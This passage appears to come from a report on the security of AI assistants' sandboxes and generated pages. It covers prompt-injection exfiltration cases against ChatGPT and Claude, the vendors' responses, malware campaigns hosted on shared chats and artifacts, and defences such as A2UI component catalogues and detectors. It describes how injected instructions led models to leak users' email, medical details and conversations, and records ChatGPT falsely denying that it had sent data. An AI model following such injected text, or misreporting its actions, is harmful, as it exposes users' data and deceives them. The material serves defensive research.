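Anthropic uses the same idea for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox limits which files the agent can change and sends its internet traffic through a proxy, running outside the sandbox, that enforces the list of domains. These limits are meant to hold even after a successful prompt injection. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Johann Rehberger, who has reported several flaws in Anthropic's products, as advising "Do not trust the model output". He argues that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of outgoing traffic.

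Anthropic tells Cowork users that isolation protects their computer and network from the code Claude runs, but does not change what Claude can read or do through access they have granted. Anthropic is less careful on its file-creation page, where it says that turning off the network "eliminates this risk entirely", then notes that data can still travel through tools connected by MCP.

Even a closed container usually depends on a few supporting services, such as one that supplies packages. In each case below, such a service carried data across a boundary the provider had meant to keep closed.

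### ChatGPT's name lookups

OpenAI described ChatGPT's container as unable to make direct outbound requests, and in September 2025 Willison considered this an advantage over Claude's container. ChatGPT does have an approved way to send data out, through custom GPTs. Before a custom GPT contacts an outside service, the user sees the destination and the data, and can refuse.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way around both safeguards. The container could not connect to outside servers, but it could still look up their domain names. A lookup turns a domain name into the numerical address computers use, and it can involve servers elsewhere on the internet, so it could carry information out of the container. OpenAI had designed the system on the assumption that a container with no connections could not send anything.

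The model also treated the container as sealed, so it did not identify the leak as a transfer that it should resist or ask the user about. In one demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a custom GPT acting as a personal doctor and described some symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. The same path could also let an attacker run commands in the container, outside the checks that apply to the model's answers.

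Pasting in a prompt from a website that promised better results or free premium features could have had the same effect as choosing a malicious GPT.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished the fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. Check Point does not describe the change, but OpenAI evidently closed the path without waiting for a model that could recognise every such leak.

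### A package store that accounts shared

OpenAI's containers requested packages from an internal store, so they could get them without internet access. A separate rule stopped containers belonging to different accounts from contacting one another, but they could all reach the same store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach information to an item in the store, and a container from another account could read it.

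On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published this finding by Alexey Bukhteyev, who also found the way around Lockdown Mode described earlier. It disproved the assumption that two containers are separate if they cannot contact each other. Blocking outside connections could not prevent this, because the data passed between two ChatGPT accounts through OpenAI's own systems.

The attacker still had to get instructions into the victim's session, through a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. After that, one ordinary message from the victim was enough to trigger the attack. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question and also fetched email data from the connected Gmail account, and that data then reached the attacker's session. Other risks depended on which apps the victim had connected.

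OpenAI shut down the store. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) reports that the path was already closed when Check Point completed its report. According to *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), from the Austrian trade publication medianet, Check Point says the same store was at the root of a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Check Point also says it had demonstrated the weakness beforehand. If the Hugging Face claim is right, the weakness mattered outside a research demonstration, but medianet does not explain the connection.

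OpenAI had fixed a smaller isolation problem earlier, in May 2024. Embrace The Red reported that all the custom GPTs one person used shared a container, so one GPT could read or overwrite another's files. That flaw was confined to a single user's account, whereas the package store connected different users.

### A permitted service with many customers

Rehberger found in October 2025 that Claude's container could reach its file interface, where Anthropic's customers upload files, even under the setting that supposedly allowed only package sources. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* shows that the allowlist wrongly treated this service as safe because Anthropic runs it. Many customers use the service, and the network rule did not check whose account was involved. Microsoft's browser policies had a similar weakness when they treated Teams and Bing as safe.

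In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions, and the attacker obtained one of the user's earlier conversations. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the signed-in user's account, which would preserve the useful connection while blocking communication with an attacker's account.

The published accounts do not report a complete fix. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that it had the same weakness, which the article called known but unresolved. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier problem but "allegedly never fixed it". TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk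 and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

In March, Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reported that Anthropic had fixed a related injection flaw and was still working on the remaining issues. In July, Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* still described the route as available by default, and the fix it announced was for a different flaw.

In another Claude case, a later deployment reopened a flaw that had been fixed. On 28 November 2025 Zenity Labs (2026), a security research group, reported that a supporting service could carry data past the container's network filter. Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a week and paid a bounty, and on 12 December Zenity retested it and found it closed. When Zenity reported the reopened flaw on 29 May 2026, Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because it was already tracking the problem from another researcher's report. Zenity does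 not mention a second fix. An automatic test that repeated the original check before each release would probably have caught the regression.

### Safety issue or security vulnerability

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report an hour after he submitted it on 25 October 2025, saying the problem was out of scope for its reporting programme because it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and published the finding. By 30 October Anthropic had confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a process error. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* gives the same sequence of events.

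There is a reasonable case for the first classification. The leak began when the model followed a stranger's instructions, and the container then connected to a destination that its rules allowed. Anthropic had also warned users that someone could trick Claude into sending their data away. On this view, the remedy is a model that resists such instructions, along with the classifier Anthropic uses to detect them and stop execution. A bounty programme that paid for every successful prompt injection might also keep receiving reports indefinitely, since eSecurity Planet quotes OpenAI as calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

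Rehberger blamed the default network configuration. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote, and he warned that users might wrongly assume the package-only setting was secure. The security blog mbgsec sided with him in its comments on *Claude Pirate* (2025). It argued that Anthropic had made its intention clear by building a hard boundary that blocked most network calls, and it called the failure "a classic bug".

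Anthropic has treated two other leaks as vulnerabilities, so it would be odd to treat Rehberger's as something else. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes the first, a high-severity flaw through which hidden instructions could leak secrets from a programmer's computer. Anthropic fixed it in June 2025, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. Zenity received the bounty for the second leak six weeks after the dispute.

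How a leak is classified affects who has to deal with it. If it is a safety issue, it goes to the people who train the model, who can make an attack less likely to succeed but can rarely rule it out. Until they rule it out, users have to watch for it. Willison thought that Anthropic's advice to monitor Claude came close to "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", though he wasn't sure what more the company could do. The account restriction that Rehberger proposed the following month was one option.

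If the leak is classified as a vulnerability, the engineers who run the container have to change a rule, and outsiders can test whether the change worked. That label seems better for all the container leaks described here, because a tighter boundary could have stopped the data from leaving even if the model still followed the malicious instructions. The model's tendency to follow them is a second fault that needs a separate fix. "Safety issue" fits better when no network rule could help, for example when hidden instructions make the model give the manager the wrong branch.

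### What a user could have noticed

| Case | Visible to the user | Why it was easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's file interface | Claude's steps, with the code for anyone who opened them | The connection went to one of Anthropic's own services |
| ChatGPT's name lookups | An ordinary answer | There was no warning or request for approval |
| ChatGPT's package store | A label beside the answer | The label was logged only after the data had been read |

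The Claude user had the best chance of stopping the script, because summarising a document does not normally require a script that contacts a server, so the extra steps might have looked odd. But the user would have had to open those steps while Claude was working, understand the code and stop it in time. Anthropic lets users review what Claude did in the container afterwards, which can help them find out what they lost but not recover it.

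Companies can do somewhat better, because owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can send a record of Cowork's activity to their own monitoring software, where a security team or an automatic rule can check for unusual behaviour. For ChatGPT, eSecurity Planet recommends disconnecting apps that people don't need and choosing "Always ask", which requires approval before a connected app acts. In the package store case, that setting might have alerted the victim before ChatGPT opened the mailbox, if it covers reading as well as making changes.

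Asking the assistant is much less reliable. In Check Point's medical demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere. It confidently said it had not, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's details.

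## Generated pages that deceive the people who open them

A sandbox that stops a page from sending data out can still display false information. In its tests of Claude's artifacts, Pluto Security found that a page built to collect passwords would have nowhere to send them, but an attacker could still publish a fake company memo, an invoice, or a status page for an outage that never happened. Someone who opens the page can then pay the invoice or follow a link to a site with no sandbox. This deception is intentional, unlike the manipulative designs described in an earlier section, which models sometimes produce without an attacker.

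A lie is more convincing in an assistant's answer, or on a page at claude.ai or chatgpt.com, than on an unknown website, because it appears to come from the assistant or the company. Researchers have demonstrated deception through assistants' answers, and criminals have used the companies' addresses to spread malware since at least December 2025.

### ChatGPhish: a stranger's alert inside the answer

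*ChatGPhish*, published by the security firm Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes how text on a web page could reappear in ChatGPT as a fake security alert. Permiso's researchers used Firefox, which lets people ask ChatGPT to summarise the page they are reading. They added instructions for the model to a software project's page on GitHub, and then to an ordinary web page of their own.

In both cases ChatGPT wrote a normal summary, then added content the researchers had chosen. For the GitHub page, it added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a working link to a site of the researchers' choice. In other versions the answer displayed a QR code, or an image that sent the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer to the researchers' server.

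The model should not have followed the page's instructions, but Permiso puts more weight on how ChatGPT displayed the result. The answer did not mark the link or the alert as coming from the web page. Check Point's fake update window, described earlier, used ChatGPT's appearance in a similar way. Permiso does not fault Firefox, because it only passed along the page's text.

A QR code is the most worrying version because scanning it with a phone bypasses the protections on the computer. The computer's browser can show where a link leads or block a known malicious site, and a password manager can detect that a sign-in page has the wrong domain. The phone may have some protections of its own.

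The main risk is deception. A user who believed the alert could lose their password to a false sign-in page. The demonstrations took nothing from the conversation, and the image revealed only that someone had read a particular page through ChatGPT. The title of Permiso's first report to OpenAI mentioned cross-site scripting, but none of the published demonstrations shows a script running in ChatGPT.

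OpenAI received that first report on 29 April and replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May. OpenAI first classed it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, evidently from someone else. Permiso asked OpenAI on 7 May to consider the wider risks, and published three weeks later without reporting a fix. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication.

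The Hacker News reports that Permiso showed in March that an email could influence Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. Emails usually pass through spam filters first, but a web page can reach the assistant whenever a visitor asks for a summary. Permiso recommends clearly separating retrieved content from the assistant's own words. This is difficult within the text of a summary, because the model writes it from the page's content, but an application could at least show which links came from the page.

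### Real campaigns at real addresses

In the criminal campaigns, someone with an account made a chat or page, shared it as any user can, and attracted visitors through search engines. This required neither prompt injection nor a software flaw.

On 5 December 2025 the security firm Huntress investigated an infected Mac. Its report, *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, traces the infection to a Google search for ways to free disk space. A shared ChatGPT conversation and a shared Grok conversation appeared near the top of the results. The Mac's owner opened the ChatGPT conversation and ran the command it recommended, which installed an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, files and other private data).

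Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a similar campaign, in which a paid Google ad led to a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as an installation guide for Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The attackers had got ChatGPT to write the guide, then tidied up the conversation to hide how. Kaspersky classes the trick as a form of ClickFix, in which people run a harmful command themselves because they think it will fix or install something.

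A shared chat can deceive people with ordinary text, such as instructions to paste a command into a computer's terminal, but that request may make some people suspicious. A rendered page can avoid it. In *LLMShare*, Maharaj (2026) of Push Security describes a page at a genuine chatgpt.com address that looked like a notice from OpenAI. It claimed that the site was too busy and offered a desktop app. The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, which supplied malware. Maharaj found that this second site showed an unrelated company's page to an automated scanner.

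Criminals have used Claude's artifacts too. In February 2026 a Google ad led Mac users to an artifact posing as a security guide, according to Cyber Security News' *Threat Actors Exploit Claude Artifacts and Google Ads*. In July, Huntress found a campaign it named FakeAgent, which began with a Bing ad for Claude's desktop app. Securonix's *FakeAgent* explains that the ad led to an artifact another user had made on the real claude.ai site. The campaign's malware reached 29 organisations.

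The latest campaign used a custom GPT that the attackers named "Plus 5.6" to make it look like an official model (Keverenge, 2026, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware*). It told visitors that the servers were overloaded and sent them to an outside page, where a fake security check asked them to run a Windows command. The command installed malware that could give an attacker access to files, the screen, the camera and the microphone.

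Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* contains the most detailed figures. From 8 April to 14 June 2026, the security company tracked a group that advertised fake downloads of Claude, ChatGPT Codex and other programming tools. The group began with pages on GitLab, which hosts websites for free, and moved to shared Claude chats on 6 May. From 21 May, all the activity Trend Micro observed took place in those chats.

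The published figures for these campaigns count different things:

| When, in 2026 | What people opened | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A Claude artifact or an article on Medium | More than 15,600 | People exposed, according to Moonlock Lab's research as reported by Anvilogic |
| 6 May to 14 June | Shared Claude chats | 626 | Visits that Trend Micro recorded |
| July | A Claude artifact | 29 | Organisations where Huntress found the malware |
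| September | Ads for a fake ChatGPT, some leading to custom GPTs | More than 40 | Infections that Huntress found, two of them tied directly to custom GPTs |

The February figure, from Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026), covers two versions of the campaign, only one of which used Claude. Trend Micro calls the visitors it counted "victims", though they were not necessarily infected. Security firms see only part of the traffic, so the true totals are probably higher.

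These numbers are still small compared with ordinary phishing. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign of fake ChatGPT payment requests that sent as many as 100,000 emails in one day. Most people ignore such emails, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in harm. But it does show that criminals do not need hosted AI pages to exploit the same brands.

### Who can open a page published on Claude

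Artifacts in Claude Code start out private. In the chat session that Pluto Security recorded, the model wrote a file, which became an artifact only when a person chose to share it. After that, who can find the page depends mainly on the user's plan.

On paid plans, each organisation decides whether its members may share artifacts with outsiders. If it allows this, anyone with the link can open the page without an account. The link contains a random code too long for a stranger to realistically guess, and Anthropic's server instructs search engines not to list the page. Pluto searched Google for such pages from Claude Code and found none.

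People on the free plan can publish pages to the open web, where search engines may list them. Pluto found a political fact-check, a start-up's landing page, an accounting case study and a university calendar in Google's results. Google runs a page's scripts before indexing it, so its results can include text that those scripts produce.

Before publishing this way, the user sees a dialog with text stating that the page will become "accessible to anyone on the internet and potentially visible in search engine results" and that the chat will stay private. The dialog also includes a notice about deceptive content and other people's information. The user must then press a button labelled "Publish & copy link".

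Pluto disagrees with some commentators who have called these indexed pages a data leak, because only the free plan offers this route and a person has to choose it after reading what will happen. That is a good argument when authors know what their page contains, but consent means less if the page includes something the author has never seen, like the planted credentials in Pluto's experiment.

Random links and search engine rules also do little to stop criminals, who want strangers to visit and can pay for an ad that leads straight to the page. The search engine rules would help more in cases like the one Huntress investigated in December, where attackers manipulated search rankings to bring shared chats to the top.

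### Whether people notice the labels

The shared ChatGPT conversation that Kaspersky found was labelled "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous" above the chat. Kaspersky thinks a careful reader would realise at once that a stranger had made the guide, but that someone less familiar with AI might trust its neat formatting and web address.

The fake outage notice also had buttons above it for showing the code and remixing the page. A programmer would probably understand from these that another user had made the notice. Someone who just wants to use ChatGPT might not, because the buttons do not show who wrote the page. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* that the FakeAgent artifact carried a disclaimer and had more than 7,000 views before it was removed.

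None of these reports measures how many visitors noticed a label and left. They show that labels do not protect everyone, but a label might still have protected many of the 7,000 viewers. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same false page with different labels and recording what they do next. One sensible label to test would state plainly that OpenAI or Anthropic did not write the page.

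Another possible remedy is to open shared pages at an address visibly different from claude.ai, so that readers would have less reason to trust them because of Anthropic's reputation. Artifacts already run on a separate domain, which protects the reader's account, but they appear inside a page at claude.ai, so the address doesn't show that the content is someone else's. The benefit of a different address might be modest, because about three quarters of the roughly 2,500 visits that Trend Micro counted came before or outside the shared Claude chats. Most of those were to GitLab pages whose addresses did not belong to any of the companies they imitated.

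### Warnings, takedowns and limits on sharing

A warning before an outside link opens could help with a page like the fake outage notice, which had to send visitors to another site for the malware. It would not help against a harmful command that the visitor copies. Huntress notes that Gatekeeper, the Mac's built-in check on downloaded software, does not inspect such commands either. Kaspersky suggests asking an AI assistant whether an unfamiliar command is safe. When Kaspersky's researchers tried this with the fake Atlas guide, ChatGPT advised against following the instructions, but people who already trust a guide have little reason to ask.

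Vendors have removed malicious pages after learning about them. Anthropic investigated Trend Micro's findings, banned the accounts responsible and disabled the shared chats. It was adding further protections to the sharing feature. But attackers can easily replace a disabled chat. Trend Micro counted at least 45 separate shared chats between 6 and 14 May, and at least 61 between 21 May and 14 June. On 9 August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty crypto wallets* reported another malicious guide at a genuine claude.ai link, again promoted with a Google ad.

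OpenAI had the same difficulty with custom GPTs. InternetUA's *Хакери ховають фейковий ChatGPT у рекламі Google і крадуть дані* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the first malicious GPT on 25 September and that researchers found a new version under another name two days later. OpenAI plans to close the custom GPT feature on 11 December 2026. This will stop attackers from using custom GPTs as a disguise, but people who built useful ones will lose them too, and attackers will still be able to misuse shared chats.

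Organisations that use Claude can turn off external sharing, which also cuts off outside access to artifacts their members have already published. Pluto Security found that external sharing was on by default in its own account. Turning it off prevents employees from exposing company secrets in public artifacts, but not from opening a stranger's artifact.

The search ad may be a better place to intervene, because most of these campaigns relied on one. Trend Micro recommends that Google check advertisers more strictly when an ad leads to a shared AI conversation. An advertising company can recognise such an address without judging whether the page looks genuine, and software companies have little reason to put an official download in a shared chat. Trend Micro also advises Anthropic to look for shared chats that contain terminal commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid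 ads. The paid ads help identify suspicious chats because programmers often share commands for good reasons but rarely advertise the conversation.

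## Limiting what a model may put on the screen

Developers use sanitisers, content security policies (CSPs) and sandboxes to make a page safe after a model has written it. An application can instead reject whole pages and let the model choose from a limited set of things to show. For the shop manager's sales chart, the model might supply only the title and the numbers to a chart component that the application's developers wrote and tested.

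### From plain text to free HTML

Each format in this table lets a model express more than the one above it:

| Format | What the model supplies | What a reviewer can check | What an attacker loses compared with free HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Characters | Every word, apart from invisible characters | Scripts, forms, automatic requests, working links and control over appearance |
| Restricted markdown | Text with headings, lists, tables and perhaps links | The text and the full address of each link | Scripts, forms, automatic requests and most control over appearance |
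| Fixed component | Values for a ready-made chart or card | Each value against its source, because developers have already reviewed the component | Scripts, and any choice of controls or layout |
| Composed screen | A selection and arrangement of approved components | A list of the components, their values and their actions | Scripts and styling of the attacker's own |
| Free HTML | Anything a browser accepts | The source, the picture and the behaviour, each of which shows only part of the page | Nothing |

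Plain text can still contain false claims or instructions to copy a harmful command, as the shared chats in the previous section did. But it can't do harm until the reader acts on it.

Markdown limits what a model can display only if the application restricts it, because the original format allows raw HTML. The security company Escape found two unrelated companies whose chat products rendered a model's markdown with raw HTML enabled and no sanitiser. A script in an answer could run in the browser of the next person to read the transcript. The application also has to block external images, because requesting one can send data out as the answer loads.

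With a fixed component, reviewers no longer have to check most of the code, but they still have to check the data, because the manager's bars for March and May could be swapped.

A model has more freedom when it composes a screen from components. In *Portal UX Agent* (2025), the user describes an interface in ordinary language and the model builds it from a fixed set of vetted components and templates, an approach the paper calls "bounded generation". ChatGPT's Intelligent UI also uses a component library, though OpenAI has not published the format it uses.

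### How A2UI builds a screen from data

A2UI (Agent to UI) is an open-source format for composed screens. Google's *Introducing A2UI* gives security as a main reason for the format, because running arbitrary code from a model can be a significant risk. According to A2UI, the production version in August 2026 was 0.9.1, and version 1.0 was a release candidate.

The application's developers first choose a catalogue, which lists the components a model may use and the settings each one accepts. A2UI's *Catalogs* describes a basic catalogue with 18 components, such as text, images, buttons and sliders, and 14 functions for tasks such as formatting a date, checking an email address or opening a link. Developers can replace this catalogue with their own.

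Under the A2UI specification (2025), the application starts a session by telling the agent which catalogues it supports. The agent's software adds the catalogue's rules and some written guidance to the model's prompt, and the model replies with a JSON description of the screen. A2UI recommends checking this description against the catalogue before display and returning any errors to the model so that it can try again. The application then draws the screen with its own components, colours and fonts.

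The agent can later change the components or the data without resending the whole screen, so approval of the first version does not cover later ones.

Version 1.0 also limits who may call a function. For example, the function that opens a link runs only when the user takes an action such as pressing a button, and the agent can't call it directly. The application enforces this rule, so it holds even if the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

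### A form with two fields

Suppose the manager wants a form for ordering stock, with one field for the product and one for the quantity. In A2UI version 1.0, the components might look like this:

```
{"id": "root", "component": "Column",
 "children": ["product", "quantity", "send"]}
{"id": "product", "component": "TextField",
 "label": "Product", "value": {"@path": "/product"}}
{"id": "quantity", "component": "TextField",
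 "label": "Quantity", "value": {"@path": "/quantity"}}
{"id": "send", "component": "Button", "child": "send_text",
 "action": {"event": {"name": "order", "context": {
   "product": {"@path": "/product"},
   "quantity": {"@path": "/quantity"}}}}}
{"id": "send_text", "component": "Text", "text": "Send order"}
```

The same form in HTML is shorter:

```
<form action="/orders" method="post">
  <label>Product <input name="product"></label>
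  <label>Quantity <input name="quantity"></label>
  <button>Send order</button>
</form>
```

A programmer would probably find the HTML easier to read, and this particular HTML is harmless. The difference is in what the reviewer has to rule out:

| Question | A2UI data | Free HTML |
|---|---|---|
| Is there anything besides two fields and a button? | Software can list the components and reject any that are not in the catalogue | Someone has to read all the markup, styles and scripts, including any that the page loads from elsewhere |
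| Where do the entries go? | To the agent that created the form | To the address in the form, unless a script sends them elsewhere |
| What does the button send? | The two values it lists, unless a setting for the whole screen adds the rest of the form's data | Every named field, including hidden ones, and anything a script adds |
| What can run while the manager types? | Functions from the catalogue, or on the agent's server | Any script in the page |
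| Are the labels honest? | A person has to judge | A person has to judge |

Software can use the same checks to answer most of these questions for every A2UI form it receives. The answer to the second question is only partly reassuring. A strict format keeps the order form from sending the entries to an unknown server, but another company may run the agent, and the format doesn't guarantee that this company is trustworthy.

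### What a catalogue leaves open

*AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) gives examples of screens that pass every format check and are still harmful. A button labelled "View invoice" might delete an account. A payment form might contain an extra field for a password, or a dashboard might show a salary where an average should be. The format check confirms that the label is text and that the action exists, but not that the label matches the action.

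Developers can prevent some of these mismatches by not letting the model choose a button's label. If a catalogue offers a separate button for deleting an account, with a label that the developers wrote, the model can't call it "View invoice".

A2UI lets a component carry separate text for screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind people. This text replaces the visible label, which is useful when a button shows only an icon. But the text can differ from the label, so a sighted reviewer could approve a button without knowing what a blind colleague will hear.

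Links and images still carry the risks described in earlier sections. The link function opens an address only after a click, but that address can still lead to a fake sign-in page. The basic catalogue's image component loads images from web addresses, so an application that uses it still needs to restrict outside images or check their addresses.

The application's own components can also contain faults. The A2UI project promises "No code execution risk", but on 4 August 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published a script-execution flaw in the project's core web library. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-10032 Detail* (2026), a function in the library did not adequately check a value supplied by the agent. If a user then clicked a button, an attacker's script could run with the privileges of the application showing the screen. The entry mentions no fix. Its description, supplied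 by Google, calls the severity critical, but the accompanying score of 6.1 out of 10 counts as medium.

This flaw shows a disadvantage of drawing components directly in the application. A script in an isolated iframe can do a lot inside the frame but has little access to anything else. A2UI should keep scripts out altogether, but one that gets in through a faulty component has the application's full access. The trade-off is still worthwhile in most cases, because developers can review and repair 18 components but can't review every page a model might write.

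### What people prefer to look at

Users lose something when the format is restricted, and the study by Leviathan and colleagues gives the best idea of how much. They took 100 random prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, and removed eight. Two raters saw each pair of results and could choose either one or neither. The researchers repeated the test with 100 prompts of their own, mostly requests for information.

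The first figure in each cell is the share of comparisons that the first format won, and the second is the share that the other format won:

| Comparison | LMArena prompts | Researchers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown against plain text | 81.1% to 1.1% | 84.0% to 13.5% |
| Model's page against markdown | 82.8% to 13.9% | 90.5% to 6.5% |
| Model's page against top search result | 90% to 6.7% | 73.5% to 19.0% |
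| Model's page against a hired developer's page | 35.3% to 50.0% | 30.0% to 55.5% |

The hired developers spent about three to five hours on each page and charged $100 to $130, so the model's pages did well given that each took a minute or two. The researchers' own prompts included requests for games, maps and a model of the solar system, which are better answered with a web page than with a few paragraphs, and this may explain the larger win over markdown.

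Raters disliked plain text so much that few products could use it for everything. The study did not test screens built from a catalogue of approved components, so it doesn't show how much of the preference for pages would extend to such screens. A booking form might lose very little if it were built this way, but a physics simulation might be impossible to build from buttons and sliders.

The newer models also made few output errors. On the LMArena prompts, Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 0%, compared with 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 60% for the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. On the researchers' prompts, the two older models had rates of 0% and 1%, so their failures depended heavily on the task. These rates measure faulty output, such as broken code, so a page with no errors could still be unsafe.

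The instructions for an early prototype of the system forbade the model's code from accessing the surrounding page or storing data in the browser. A model can break such a rule by mistake or under an attacker's influence. Limiting the model to a catalogue that offers neither ability removes the means of breaking it.

### Whether a stricter format is faster or more reliable

A2UI is advertised as fast and reliable as well as secure. A description of a screen is often shorter than the equivalent page, so a model might plausibly finish it sooner and make fewer mistakes. Huang (2026) tested this in *Shorter Is Not Cheaper*, using animated explanations of subjects such as pendulums and binary search.

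Huang designed a data format for animations and asked three Claude models and Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, to answer 20 requests both in that format and as free-form web pages. With reasoning on, answers in the data format were 25–48% shorter than the web pages, but no model produced them significantly faster. The Claude models reasoned for much longer before writing in the data format. Qwen3-14B reasoned at length either way, so the shorter answers saved little time.

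The stricter format was not more reliable either. After one chance to correct errors, 95–100% of the free-form web pages worked, depending on the model. In the stricter format, Qwen3-14B produced a valid description in only 33% of attempts, and 17% passed every content test, compared with 62% of its web pages.

The models had to learn Huang's format from the prompt, but their training data presumably included a lot of HTML. Huang cites another study in which two small models produced valid A2UI for 3% and 62% of requests, while a small model with extra training came close to a leading model's quality. The disadvantage may shrink as models are trained on more examples of these formats. For now, security is a better reason than speed to choose a component catalogue.

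An invalid description is also a fairly safe failure. The application can reject it and show an error or plain text, which annoys the user but exposes nothing.

### Free HTML inside a restricted screen

A2UI also lets developers add a component that holds a complete HTML app. Google's *A2UI and MCP Apps* recommends the application's own components for standard parts of a screen and an isolated frame for complex, highly customised ones. In Google's demonstration, a game of Pong runs in the frame while ordinary A2UI components show the score. The agent sends the game's entire code as a value inside the A2UI data.

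An A2UI screen may therefore contain a program, so reviewers have to check the catalogue as well as the screen. Anything inside the HTML component needs the same checks as any other generated page. The predeclared templates in MCP Apps help when the host reviews them in advance.

In A2UI's guide to this arrangement, the app sits inside two nested iframes, and the inner one has an opaque origin. The guide is inconsistent about new windows. Its list of permissions includes the one that allows them, but according to its explanation, leaving that permission out prevents data leaks. Developers should resolve this inconsistency before they copy the example, because data left ChatGPT's preview through a new window.

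Google also describes the reverse arrangement, in which an MCP App draws A2UI components inside its own isolated frame. Google presents this mainly as a way to add generated interfaces to older applications. It is also more secure, because a faulty component would have only the frame's access.

### Checking a page before anyone sees it

An application can inspect output in any format before displaying it. Secret scanning searches for text that looks like a password or access key. It can read the parts of a page that a browser never displays, so it might have caught the credentials in Pluto Security's experiment. It would miss private information that doesn't look like a password or key, such as last month's sales total.

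A scanner also has to allow for keys that belong in the page. In the early prototype that Leviathan and colleagues describe, software added working keys for services such as Google Maps after the model had finished. A scanner would miss these keys if it ran before that step, and would have to distinguish them from stolen keys if it ran afterwards. A scanner's error rate on ordinary program code might not apply to such pages.

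Static analysis examines code without running it. It can list a generated page's forms, scripts and outside addresses, but may miss an address that a script assembles later. FlowCheck, the static analysis tool from an earlier section, found all 30 planted faults of the kinds it could describe, but could fully check just under half of the failures found in real generated apps.

A second model can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule for. But a model that reads only the source tends to approve features that don't work, as an earlier section explained, and one that gets only a screenshot can't detect hidden content. Either reviewer could also follow instructions that an attacker wrote into the material under review. The error rates given earlier for FlowCheck and model reviewers concern broken features or users' preferences, so they don't show how often either check would catch an attack.

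Uddin and Hajira did measure detection of harmful screens, using descriptions in the style of A2UI. They generated 3,000 harmless descriptions and altered others to make 1,000 malicious ones. Their software reduced each description to 18 numbers, such as how many components it had and how often a harmless label accompanied a risky action. They then tested three detectors on 800 of the descriptions:

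| Detector | Malicious screens caught, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 600 | Training examples of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 148 | 3 | Needed |
| Autoencoder, which learns what harmless screens look like | 147 | 39 | Not needed |
| Isolation forest, which looks for outliers | 87 | 28 | Not needed |

The best detector caught every screen that an attacker had stuffed with extra components, but it did worst on swapped button labels. The 18 numbers describe the screen as a whole, so one false label among twenty components barely changes them. Uddin and Hajira suggest examining each component separately, which should be easier with A2UI than with HTML because each button's label and action are explicit in A2UI.

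A quarter of the test screens were malicious, but real attacks are probably much rarer, so a false alarm rate of 0.5% could still mean that most alarms are false. If one screen in 1,000 were malicious and the detector performed as it did in the test, it would catch 74 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 screens and raise about 500 false alarms. The test also used synthetic data and did not include attackers who adapt to the detector. An application could reasonably respond to an alarm by asking for confirmation before a payment or deletion, but blocking every flagged screen would mostly block harmless ones.
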